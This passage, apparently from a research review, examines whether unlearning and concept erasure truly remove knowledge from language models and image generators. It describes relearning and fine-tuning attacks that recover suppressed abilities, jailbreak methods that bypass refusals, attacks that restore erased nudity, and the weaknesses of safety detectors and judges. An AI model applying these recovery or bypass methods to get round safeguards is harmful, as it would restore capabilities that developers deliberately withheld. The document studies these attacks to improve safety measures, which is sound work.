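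The accuracy result is good evidence that refusal training left factual knowledge in place. The test takes whichever of the four options the model assigns the highest probability, so it can get an answer even from a model that would otherwise refuse. The product is less reliable, because a fully compliant model with no knowledge would score 0.25 by guessing at random. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) also found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions, so the smallest Llama model's 55% may reflect little real knowledge.

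Some ways of removing the safeguards also lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, a drop the product doesn't capture. All ten models date from 2024, and their developers had not designed the safeguards to withstand further training.

### Recovering facts that the new training leaves out

Unlearning needs a stricter test, because training a model on forgotten facts can teach them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by splitting the facts into two sets, T and V. They made the model unlearn both, trained it again on T alone, and tested it on V. They chose facts that can't be inferred from each other, such as the years of unrelated events. If the model recovers the facts in V, it must have kept them.

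They also give an exact definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterwards. Unlearning has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, and the training text had said so, the weights after successful unlearning should not differ in any predictable way. Nobody can check this directly, so accuracy on V serves as an estimate.

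The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. One of the three unlearning methods combined gradient ascent on the forgotten facts with ordinary training on other text. Another trained the model on wrong answers. The third was RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a random vector and keeps other activations close to their old values. Deeb and Roger compared accuracy on V with that of the original model after the same training on T:

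recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the model had lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other subjects through unlearning.

The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one 62%, the recovery rate would be 89%, but a model that guessed at random would get 36%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores would lower the 89% to 82%. That is still far higher than we would expect if the knowledge had been removed. Because T doesn't contain the answers to V, this result is much stronger evidence of suppression than ordinary relearning would be.

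Deeb and Roger also used fine-tuning to teach a model randomly generated birthdays, then made it unlearn them. Their results suggest that facts learned this way are harder to recover after unlearning than facts from pretraining. Benchmarks like TOFU, which teach a model new facts shortly before unlearning, may therefore make unlearning methods look more robust than they are.

### When a model seems ruined

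Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, studied what happens when unlearning requests accumulate. They gave Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, 100 successive requests to forget scientific abstracts and computer code, then briefly fine-tuned it on all the text it was supposed to have forgotten. The table shows the results of gradient ascent at three learning rates, which set the size of each weight update. The original model's accuracy was 78.9% on the text to forget and 65.5% on the text to keep.

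| Learning rate | Text to forget, after unlearning | Text to forget, after relearning | Text to keep, after unlearning | Text to keep, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

At the two lower rates, the model seemed ruined but recovered almost completely. The last column is the most informative because the researchers fine-tuned the model only on the text to forget. Such brief training probably could not have taught the model everything else, so most of its ability on the text to keep must have survived.

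Recovery on the text the model was meant to forget is weaker evidence, because Xu and colleagues trained the model on that text and had no retain-only model for comparison. Accuracy rose above its original level, and they suggest that unlearning may have strengthened the model's representation of the text, but the extra training is a simpler explanation.

At the highest rate, the model didn't recover, but it had also lost everything else. Before relearning, its activations on the text to forget had shifted by an average of about 133 at that rate, compared with roughly 10 to 12 at the others. A large shift predicted permanent damage, but damage this broad is of little use to a developer who wants to remove one subject.

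Xu and colleagues also describe a case of seemingly irreversible forgetting with less general damage, using a method that changes only the weights it identifies as influential. Accuracy on the text to forget fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised it to only 31.5%. But this test was much gentler than the main experiments, in which fine-tuning on as little as 10% of the forgotten text was enough to restore performance. Accuracy on the text to keep had also fallen by 14 percentage points. The result shows that this kind of unlearning can persist after fine-tuning on unrelated text, but it is poor evidence that the capability was removed.

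### Why forgotten facts come back so easily

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation based on principal components, the directions along which a model's activations vary from one text to another. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few dominant components accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning changed the activations mainly along these components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Unlearning changed the activations less along the minor components, but relearning reversed a smaller share of that change.

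They derive an approximate formula for the share of the change that relearning reverses along component k:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ²·t)

Here σ² is the variance along that component, t is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If c·σ²·t is 3 for a dominant component, relearning reverses 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, c·σ²·t is 0.03 and relearning reverses only 3%. The derivation treats the network as roughly linear during training, so the formula is best read as describing the general pattern.

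The proposed remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), ignores the dominant directions when calculating how far the model is from having forgotten. Xiao and colleagues added it to MLP Breaking, which disrupts the layers thought to store facts, and to CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates. They then ran Deeb and Roger's test. Each cell shows accuracy on V before and after training on T.

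| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| With MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
| With CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

The original model scored 57.6%, 64.0% and 68.4% on the three sets. With both additions, accuracy after retraining stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing, and general knowledge barely declined. Most of the improvement came from CIR, since MCU alone lowered the final scores by only 1 to 4 points. But CIR also steers unlearning away from dominant directions, so its success supports the explanation. When the researchers had MCU ignore random directions instead of dominant ones, the combined method did no better than CIR alone.

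These are among the best results for any method that edits a finished language model, but the test may be particularly likely to miss knowledge that this kind of unlearning leaves in the model. Training on T can recover V only if it reverses a change that affects both. MCU and CIR avoid the directions that many facts share and alter ones more specific to each fact. If they hid every fact separately, training on T might not help with V even though the answers were still in the model. A useful test would be to retrain the model on V itself and compare how quickly it learns those facts with how quickly a model that never knew them does.

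*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) introduced another method that slowed recovery without preventing it. The study compared several unlearning methods, each of which had reduced WMDP accuracy to about 40%. With sufficiently strong intervention, accuracy recovered in every case.

### Starting again with new weights

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would resist relearning if its outputs matched those of a retain-only model. The researchers trained a small model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a retain-only model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the retain-only model's outputs in both languages until the difference was close to zero. A measure like FADE, which compares only outputs, would have rated this as nearly perfect unlearning.

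When the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the copy learned it much faster than the retain-only model. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean at about the same speed as the retain-only model. The two copies behaved almost identically before fine-tuning, so the difference in speed must have come from what the bilingual model's weights had kept. An experiment with arithmetic, where the unwanted abilities were multiplication and division, gave the same result.

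This suggests that developers can suppress an ability with ordinary unlearning and then use distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the suppressed one. The new model never had the ability and learns little about it from the outputs it imitates. In the experiments, distilled models relearned much more slowly than models that had only been unlearned, and some were nearly as slow as the retain-only model. The result depended on the original unlearning. In arithmetic, RMU damaged the wanted abilities more than another method did, and distillation helped less after RMU.

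Training a new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise called UNDO. It partly erases the suppressed model's weights before distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α·β × random weights

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, an old weight of 2.0 and a random weight of 0.4 give 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.824. Distillation then repairs the damage. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80% of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

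Distillation has some of the strongest evidence of any method for making unlearning last, because Lee and colleagues compared distilled models with models that never had the ability. However, those comparisons used small models and abilities that are easy to separate. English text contains little Korean, whereas a model that keeps ordinary biology also keeps much of what it needs to understand dangerous biology. They report that their distillation method, UNDO, also improved robustness on WMDP, which is a more realistic case. Using it would still require more than half the compute of another pretraining run.

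*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* relies on a similar idea. Its method repeatedly shrinks the weights and adds random noise, which with enough repetitions would make the model equivalent to an untrained one. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) disputes that unlearning is more robust the further it moves the weights. Distance doesn't show which weights moved, so random damage can score as well as careful unlearning. The study reports that resistance to relearning is more reliably predicted by a measure of whether the changes affect weights important for the forgotten data and spare those important for the rest.

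### Models that never read the text

Several groups have pretrained language models on filtered text, which produces something close to a retain-only model. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which amounted to about 8 to 9% of all documents. The filtered models did far worse than an unfiltered one on the hazardous biology questions, but about as well on other subjects.

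The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of scientific text that the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this training over 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added after pretraining could resist. Earlier methods had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

An experiment with harmless text is even more useful for telling removal from suppression. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions did not improve. Circuit breaking, one of the comparison methods, trains a model to produce very different activations on hazardous text than it did before. Its effect quickly disappeared under the same fine-tuning. The articles didn't teach the filtered models the missing knowledge,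 so the model with circuit breaking must have kept it.

### How much head start unlearning leaves

Rathi and Radford came close to measuring the relearning ratio directly. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Some models never saw the documents that a classifier had labelled medical. Others saw those documents with individual medical tokens replaced by a placeholder. Replacing tokens removed much more medical knowledge than filtering documents. The largest model trained with token replacement predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

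They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, a model unlearned with RMU needed about one-thirteenth as many tokens as the model pretrained without medical tokens, and about two-thirds as many as the document-filtered model.

The same unlearned model therefore appears to have a large head start or a fairly small one, depending on the comparison. The document-filtered model had probably learned some medicine from passing mentions in other documents, so it is a weaker standard for removal. The ratio of 0.08 is strong evidence that RMU left much of the ability in place.

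The unlearned model also started with a much larger error on medical text than the filtered models, but that error dropped almost immediately during fine-tuning.

### Suppression during pretraining

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added active suppression to filtering. A classifier first removed the documents most related to medicine from the models' training text. Every 50 training steps, the models also took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model then had to train on to match an unfiltered model's error on such papers.

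| Method | 113 million weights | 521 million weights | 1,030 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression raised the amount of data needed for retraining about twentyfold, to 2.09 million tokens. That is still only 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining, so every model in the table can be retrained with relatively little data. The filtered model needed about 75,000 words, roughly the length of a novel.

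This seems to conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' figure of 300 million tokens, but the two studies measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi measure how well a model predicts medical papers, which can improve quickly as it picks up their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues test specific facts. A filtered model may learn the style of medical papers long before it learns much medicine. The models also differ in size and in how much they could have known about the subject without filtering.

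The suppressed model learned more slowly than models that had seen little or nothing of the subject, as the model with edit C did in the earlier invented example. It therefore probably had some obstacle to learning as well as a lack of knowledge, so the twentyfold increase doesn't mean that suppression removed more than filtering did. Glarou and Jaggi leave the cause open.

A model's error before relearning can also be a very misleading guide to how much training it needs to relearn. Two models with 113 million weights each differed only in whether ordinary training and suppression shared the running averages used to compute weight updates. Suppression raised the error on medical papers by 0.47 in one model and 10.99 in the other, but both then took about the same number of tokens to relearn.

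Suppression became more effective as the models grew, though only up to about 1 billion weights. Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion weights, and O'Brien and colleagues' had 6.9 billion. All of these models are far smaller than current frontier models, which may learn a missing subject from far fewer examples.

### Refusing without knowing, and answering from the prompt

Filtered models also let researchers study refusal without the underlying knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that the training only had to teach it to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The document-filtered model did worse and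 refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

A model can also answer questions about facts it never learned if the prompt supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models performed well. Filtering had kept the facts out of their weights, but the models could still use facts from a passage they were given.

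Under the retain-only standard, this doesn't count against removal, but it still matters for safety if a model can search the web. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts, but the protection failed when the researchers also fine-tuned the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper may gain little from having a model read it. This is less reassuring when the user can't understand the paper without help.

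## Whether images are easier to check than text

Some of the language-model experiments included models that had never learned the subject, a control that most studies of concept erasure lack. The case for studying image generators anyway needs four premises. None of the studies discussed so far makes the whole argument, so this is a reconstruction:

- People can check an image generator's outputs more easily than a language model's.
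- The right controls, such as retain-only models, are cheaper to build.
- Concept erasure is the same kind of edit as safety training in language models.
- What researchers learn from image generators therefore also holds for language models.

Support for these premises is scattered. *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge* (2025) lists "simply inspecting model outputs" among the existing ways to test erasure, which comes close to the premise about checking. On controls, Friedrich and colleagues trained a series of generators on different data, but this shows only that they had the resources to do so. Mansi and colleagues describe retraining on curated data as expensive and often ineffective, because a generator can assemble unwanted content from harmless parts. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UNLEARNCANVAS*, treat concept erasure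 and language-model unlearning as branches of one field, and Cho and colleagues score both with the same measure. None of these studies explicitly defends the last premise.

The premise about checking is the most intuitive of the four, and it is partly right.

### What a person can see

Almost anyone can tell at a glance whether a picture contains a golf ball. Partial recovery is often visible too. For example, cat fur can be seen in the SAE-Audit pictures, which a detector had counted as failures. With text, however, most readers cannot tell a half-correct poison recipe from a fully correct one.

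Researchers can also watch a picture develop. At any denoising step, they can compute what the finished latent would be if the denoiser's current noise estimate were correct, then decode it into a picture. If a church appears at step 10 and disappears by step 30, the erased model must have started to generate one. A language model's partial answer is just as easy to display, but its early words may give no evidence of whether the model can produce the rest.

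A few pictures aren't enough to check a model. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) warns that tests with fixed random seeds create a "safety illusion", since an edit may work for some starting noises and fail for others. Researchers therefore generate pictures in bulk. For *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025), each model produced four pictures for each of 5,056 prompts, or 20,224 pictures per model. *TILDE* (2026) uses about 10,000 pictures for every version of a model. At five seconds a picture, one person would need almost 14 hours to check one version.

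Detectors therefore do most of the checking. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) even builds one into its definition of success:

F(I) ≠ c\*

Here I is the picture, c\* is the target concept and F is a recognition model such as CLIP. Under this definition, a picture that plainly shows the target still counts as successful unlearning if F fails to recognise the target.

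### How often detectors are right

*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested the usual detectors on labelled pictures. ResNet-50 sorts photographs into 1,000 everyday categories. NudeNet looks for exposed body parts, and Q16 labels pictures as safe or harmful. CLIP can classify a picture by choosing which of two captions, such as "church" or "bird", fits it better.

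The table covers pictures made by the base model. Half the pictures in each set showed the target, so the false-alarm rate can be calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | Target | Targets found | False alarms on other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Church | 75.8% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | Parachute | 70.2% | 0.1% |
| CLIP, two captions | Church | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| CLIP, two captions | Van Gogh's style | 78.8% | 4.7% |
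| CLIP, two captions | Nudity | 99.4% | 43.6% |
| NudeNet | Nudity | 56.9% | 0.2% |
| Q16 | Nudity | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Objects are clearly the easiest targets, at least for CLIP. ResNet-50 almost never detects a church that isn't there, but it misses about a quarter of the real ones. If Lu et al. and Liu and Zhang used similar classifiers, this may partly explain why their base models scored only 75 to 78%, since some of the objects counted as missing could have been in the pictures.

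The captions also make the task easier. CLIP only has to classify a picture as closer to a church or a bird, but a model with churches erased might draw a town hall instead. The simpler CLIP similarity score, which measures how well one caption fits a picture, did worse. Its scores for pictures with and without the target overlapped substantially, both for nudity and for Van Gogh's style.

NudeNet missed more than two-fifths of the nude pictures. Some of them may have been hard cases, so the researchers selected 300 generated pictures in which nudity was easy to recognise. NudeNet found an exposed body part in only 73% of them. The researchers also built a new classifier by fine-tuning CLIP on labelled real and generated pictures. It was right about 98 to 99% of the time on generated pictures for all four targets. Many detector errors are therefore avoidable, though the classifier's test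 pictures closely resembled its training pictures, and erased models may produce odder ones.

### When a nudity detector sees too much

*VisualErase* (2026) found that NudeNet, a nudity detector, can overcount successful attacks. The paper tested two attacks on its own erased model, and NudeNet counted 19.5% of attempts as successes for one and 30.5% for the other. A stricter rule, which required recognisable explicit anatomy, counted none. NudeNet had flagged blurred patches, armour, puppets, male torsos and fully covered people.

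The developers had set the rule's thresholds using 83 pictures with human labels. The rule found 15 of the 19 that showed explicit anatomy and raised no false alarms on the other 64. Since it missed about a fifth of the real cases there, it could have missed a few here too, but it is unlikely to have missed dozens.

NudeNet's false-alarm rate is 0.2% in one study and apparently far higher in the other, and the prompts probably account for much of the difference. The harmless pictures in the first study came from prompts such as a girl playing by a lake. *VisualErase* used attacks designed to bring back nudity, which tend to make an erased model produce pictures that fall just short of it. The definitions differ too, since the first study counts a bare male chest as nudity. A detector's false-alarm rate therefore depends on the pictures and on what researchers count as the target.

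Researchers also choose different settings for NudeNet, which gives each finding a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts findings above 0.6 and includes exposed feet, armpits and bellies. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) requires 0.7 and counts only four kinds of exposure. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) raises the threshold to 0.8 because of false alarms at lower settings. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.6 for FLUX, to match earlier studies. Nudity rates within one table are comparable, but the same rate may mean something quite different in another paper.

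A low rate of detected nudity can also mean that the model is failing to draw people. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, one erasure method left no detectable person in up to 38.58% of pictures that should have contained one. A test that used only a nudity detector would count those pictures as successes.

### Vision-language models as judges

More recent studies often use a vision-language model as the judge, asking it a question such as "Is there a church in the image?" George, Murata and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, found these judges much more reliable than older classifiers, especially for celebrities and styles. Replacing their judge with other vision-language models changed the main results by at most 2% and did not change the ranking of methods. Saha and colleagues compared CLIP with three vision-language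 models on objects with a given size, colour or material. The four judges' average rates for erased objects differed by less than 3 percentage points for every erasure method.

Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right, because models trained on similar data can make similar mistakes. Comparisons with people are rarer and mostly less precise. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) had both people and GPT-5 rate pictures in seven categories, from nudity to relationships between objects, and found the same overall trend in both sets of ratings. That supports using a judge like GPT-5 to compare methods but doesn't give its error rate on single pictures. Alam and colleagues did check against human labels and found error rates of about one in ten in each direction.

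### A rare concept and a good detector

In an invented example, an erased model makes 10,000 pictures, and 1% of them contain the target concept. A detector flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

- Correct alarms: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- False alarms: 0.02 × 9,900 = 198

The detector flags 288 pictures, so the study reports a rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. Only about a third of the flags are correct. Generating a million pictures wouldn't correct the estimate, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the detector's bias.

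Researchers who know both error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, the correct answer. But if they know only that the false-alarm rate lies between 1% and 2.8%, the concept's true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.1% of pictures.

These errors have much less effect on measurements of large recoveries. If a recovery test raised the true rate to 30%, the same detector would report 28.4%. Detector errors are therefore a minor problem when a learned vector brings back UCE's erased objects in most pictures, but a serious one when a developer wants to show that a concept is gone. In the second case, it would help to have people check every flagged picture and a random sample of the rest. Checking the 288 flagged pictures would take less than half an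 hour.

### Styles, faces and copyright

Close inspection doesn't always settle whether an image is in a particular style. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on WikiArt, a collection of real artworks, and it named the right style for 85.4% of the test paintings. On images from a generator fine-tuned on the same collection, its accuracy was only 56.7%. The generator may have imitated some styles badly, but without a clear boundary for each style, it is hard to tell its failures from the classifier's.

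For their own benchmark, Zhang and colleagues used an online image editor to convert photographs into 60 preset styles. A classifier recognised these styles in 98% of generated pictures. The presets are more uniform than a painter's work, which makes the benchmark easier to score, but a result for its "Van Gogh" is about the preset rather than the painter's work. A classifier can also miss a lot. Using FADE, Cho and colleagues found models that avoided Van Gogh's style by producing pictures with hardly any style.

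Some faces are easier to check than others. Millions of people could say whether a picture shows Taylor Swift, but only acquaintances could check the likeness of a private individual, who may have a stronger reason to want it erased. Copyright raises a different problem, because whether a cartoon mouse is too similar to Mickey Mouse is partly a legal judgement. Saha and colleagues avoid these cases by limiting their benchmark to attributes that recognition models can verify.

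### How reliable text judges are

Researchers who test chatbots also collect far more answers than people can read, so they usually have another language model judge which are harmful. Some of these judges agree well with people. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a judge and a human annotator labelled 185 answers and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 on unsafe compliance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

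Judges can miss unsafe answers or wrongly flag safe ones. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), experts checked 270 answers. The published figures imply that the judge missed 26 of about 195 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 10 safe ones. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, the judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe answers but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, often because the subject sounded dangerous.

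*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most negative result. It compared four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human-verified labels on answers from four models under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. But the researchers labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already called harmful. The sample therefore leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right, and it can't show how often StrongREJECT misses harmful answers.

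By the study's counts, people judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers (22%) harmful, though its text reverses the percentages. One attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so even a low false-alarm rate will eventually produce an apparent success. Dombrowski and colleagues also used StrongREJECT to measure compliance. The increase they found after removing safeguards is probably too large to consist mainly of false alarms, but smaller differences need more careful interpretation.

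In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found a failure that bears directly on recovery by further training. They fine-tuned four small models on harmless tasks, then asked each one 1,840 harmful questions. Models trained on ARC, a set of school science questions answered with a single letter, often answered the harmful questions with a single letter too. Llama Guard, a widely used safety judge, called many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

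When one 8-billion-weight model was trained on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the share of its answers that Llama Guard flagged rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. This doesn't by itself show that harmless fine-tuning brought back a suppressed tendency to help with harmful requests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute such results at least partly to a loss of capability that the judge misclassifies as a loss of safety, and they recommend also measuring how coherent the answers are. A person would have seen immediately that an answer of "C" is harmless, so text isn't always slow to check.

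The results also depended on the choice of questions. After training on school mathematics, another model looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on a second.

### When a compliant answer is useless

Even a perfect judge of compliance couldn't establish that a model still has the relevant knowledge, because a model can comply by inventing a procedure. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human labelers marked an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail or its code wouldn't run. That is reasonable for studying refusal, but it doesn't show whether unlearning has removed anything.

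Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, explain why dangerous answers are so hard to grade. Judging them takes expertise, and researchers also need to know how well the model would have answered without its safeguards. They therefore made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, used known methods to get around the refusals, and checked the answers against the correct ones. They measured the loss as

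loss = (original accuracy − accuracy after bypassing the refusal) / original accuracy

and counted only questions that the model answered. If accuracy fell from 90% to 45%, for example, the loss would be 50%.

Some methods barely reduced accuracy in mathematics, while others that were about as good at getting answers reduced it by up to 92%. The knowledge can't have disappeared, because gentler methods recovered nearly all of it from the same models. A wrong answer after a recovery test is therefore weak evidence of removal, because the test itself may have caused the error.

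The loss seems to shrink as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreak methods on Anthropic's Claude models. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Across the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on one that mainly tested recall. So researchers who test recall are less likely to mistake a disrupted model for one that has lost its knowledge.

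### Questions with known answers

Both studies could measure accuracy because their questions had known answers. Such tests are easier to score than pictures, since a program only has to compare a letter or number with the answer key. Scoring them requires no detector, so it avoids the kind of false alarms in the invented example. The main error comes from the limited number of questions, and researchers can calculate its size.

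Multiple-choice questions can also reveal knowledge that a model doesn't give in open-ended answers, as in Dombrowski and colleagues' tests of models that normally refuse. Denoising error, which Cho and colleagues used for FADE, is a rough equivalent for image generators, but it is much harder to interpret than a right or wrong answer.

These tests measure whether a model can recognise a correct fact, which is much easier than planning and carrying out a procedure. Dombrowski and colleagues would have preferred realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but they knew of no such benchmark and noted that publishing one could itself be a security risk. Open-ended dangerous advice in text is therefore hard to check, and pictures of a simple object such as a golf ball are far more convenient to study.

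### Which abilities are easy to check

How easy an output is to check depends more on the kind of ability being tested than on whether the output is an image or text. Common objects and famous faces are easy to check, and arithmetic and isolated facts are even easier. Imitations of someone's style, whether painted or written, are hard to score because people disagree about what counts as that style. Checking a dangerous procedure takes an expert, whether the model describes it in text or draws it as a diagram.

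An image of a golf ball is therefore easier to check than a plan for a chemical weapon, but no easier than the year the World Health Organization was founded. Deeb and Roger could use questions about such facts to test whether knowledge had survived unlearning, without asking anyone to judge the answers.

Images still have an advantage over text when an ability only partly returns. An image can show which parts came back, while a wrong year in a text answer reveals little about what the model has kept. Researchers get this benefit only if they look at the images themselves, because a detector reduces each image to a yes or no.

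## Whether findings carry over from image generators to language models

Image generators are easy to check, but they are good model organisms only if results from them also hold for language models. The table compares the main findings so far.

| | Image generators | Language models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of edit | Erasing objects, styles, people or nudity | Unlearning facts or subjects; refusal training | Erasure resembles unlearning; refusal training has no image counterpart |
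| Recovery by input | Learned vectors brought back objects in 71% of pictures after UCE, but 0.6% after gradient ascent | Some ways around a refusal cost almost no accuracy in mathematics | Agree that an ability can survive |
| Recovery by harmless training | Training on other celebrities brought back erased faces after ESD, but not after UCE | Training on unrelated articles undid circuit breaking | Agree that some edits don't last |
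| Internal evidence | Added directions brought back the concept in 40 of 67 cases | Small models kept an old ability under a wrapper | Agree, but the tests differ |
| Never-trained control | A generator that had seen almost no art learned painters' styles about as well as Stable Diffusion 1.4 | A model that had never seen medical words needed 13 times as much retraining as an unlearned one | Differ; the image study had no erased model |

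Research on both image generators and language models has found that an edit can hide an ability without removing it, but researchers have rarely applied the same edit and the same test to both. Gradient ascent has been used on both, but with different tests. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, nearly every attempt to recover the ability failed, though none of those attempts changed the weights. On the language model Yi-6B, brief further training reversed the edit almost completely at two of three learning rates. Gradient ascent may work better on image generators, or further training may be a harsher test. Fine-tuning the edited image generator would help distinguish between these explanations.

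The results for never-trained models seem to conflict. Quick relearning was weak evidence that painters' styles had been suppressed rather than removed, but strong evidence in the case of medicine. This difference probably depends more on the kind of ability than on whether the model produces images or text. A competent generator can pick up a style from a few dozen paintings, whereas learning medicine requires a large vocabulary and thousands of separate facts. The faces of several hundred people might be a fairer image counterpart to medicine.

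Cho and colleagues used one measure, FADE, on both language models and image generators, and found a similar pattern. Models trained only on the retained data, which had never seen the forgotten data, made consistent wrong guesses. Asked about an invented author's father, three such language models all gave a high probability to "a respected dermatologist in Taipei", with a surprisal of 0.9 to 1.9 nats. After unlearning, the surprisal of that answer was between 21 and 2,112 nats, depending on the method. The retain-only image generators shared a wrong style that the erased models didn't reproduce. But the five unlearning methods for text were all different from the four for images, so the agreement reflects common practice in the two fields rather than how one method behaves in both.

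### What never-trained models cost

Part of the case for image generators is that retain-only models should be cheaper to build for pictures than for text. For language models, one can estimate the cost from a common rule of thumb, which is six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens:

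6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

An A100 graphics processor can perform at most 312 trillion such operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the training would take about 51,000 hours. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, which had 1.03 billion weights and trained on roughly 21 billion tokens, would take about 290 hours at the same speed.

| Model | Weights | A100 hours |
|---|---|---|
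| Stable Diffusion 1.4, with art | 0.86 billion (denoiser) | 150,000 |
| Blank Canvas, almost no art | same design | 11,432 |
| Language model without biological-threat documents | 6.9 billion | about 51,000 (estimate) |
| Language model without most medical documents | 1.03 billion | about 290 (estimate) |

Image generators have no price advantage over small language models. The billion-weight language model cost about a fortieth as much as Blank Canvas, and researchers can train dozens of such models to measure the variation between runs.

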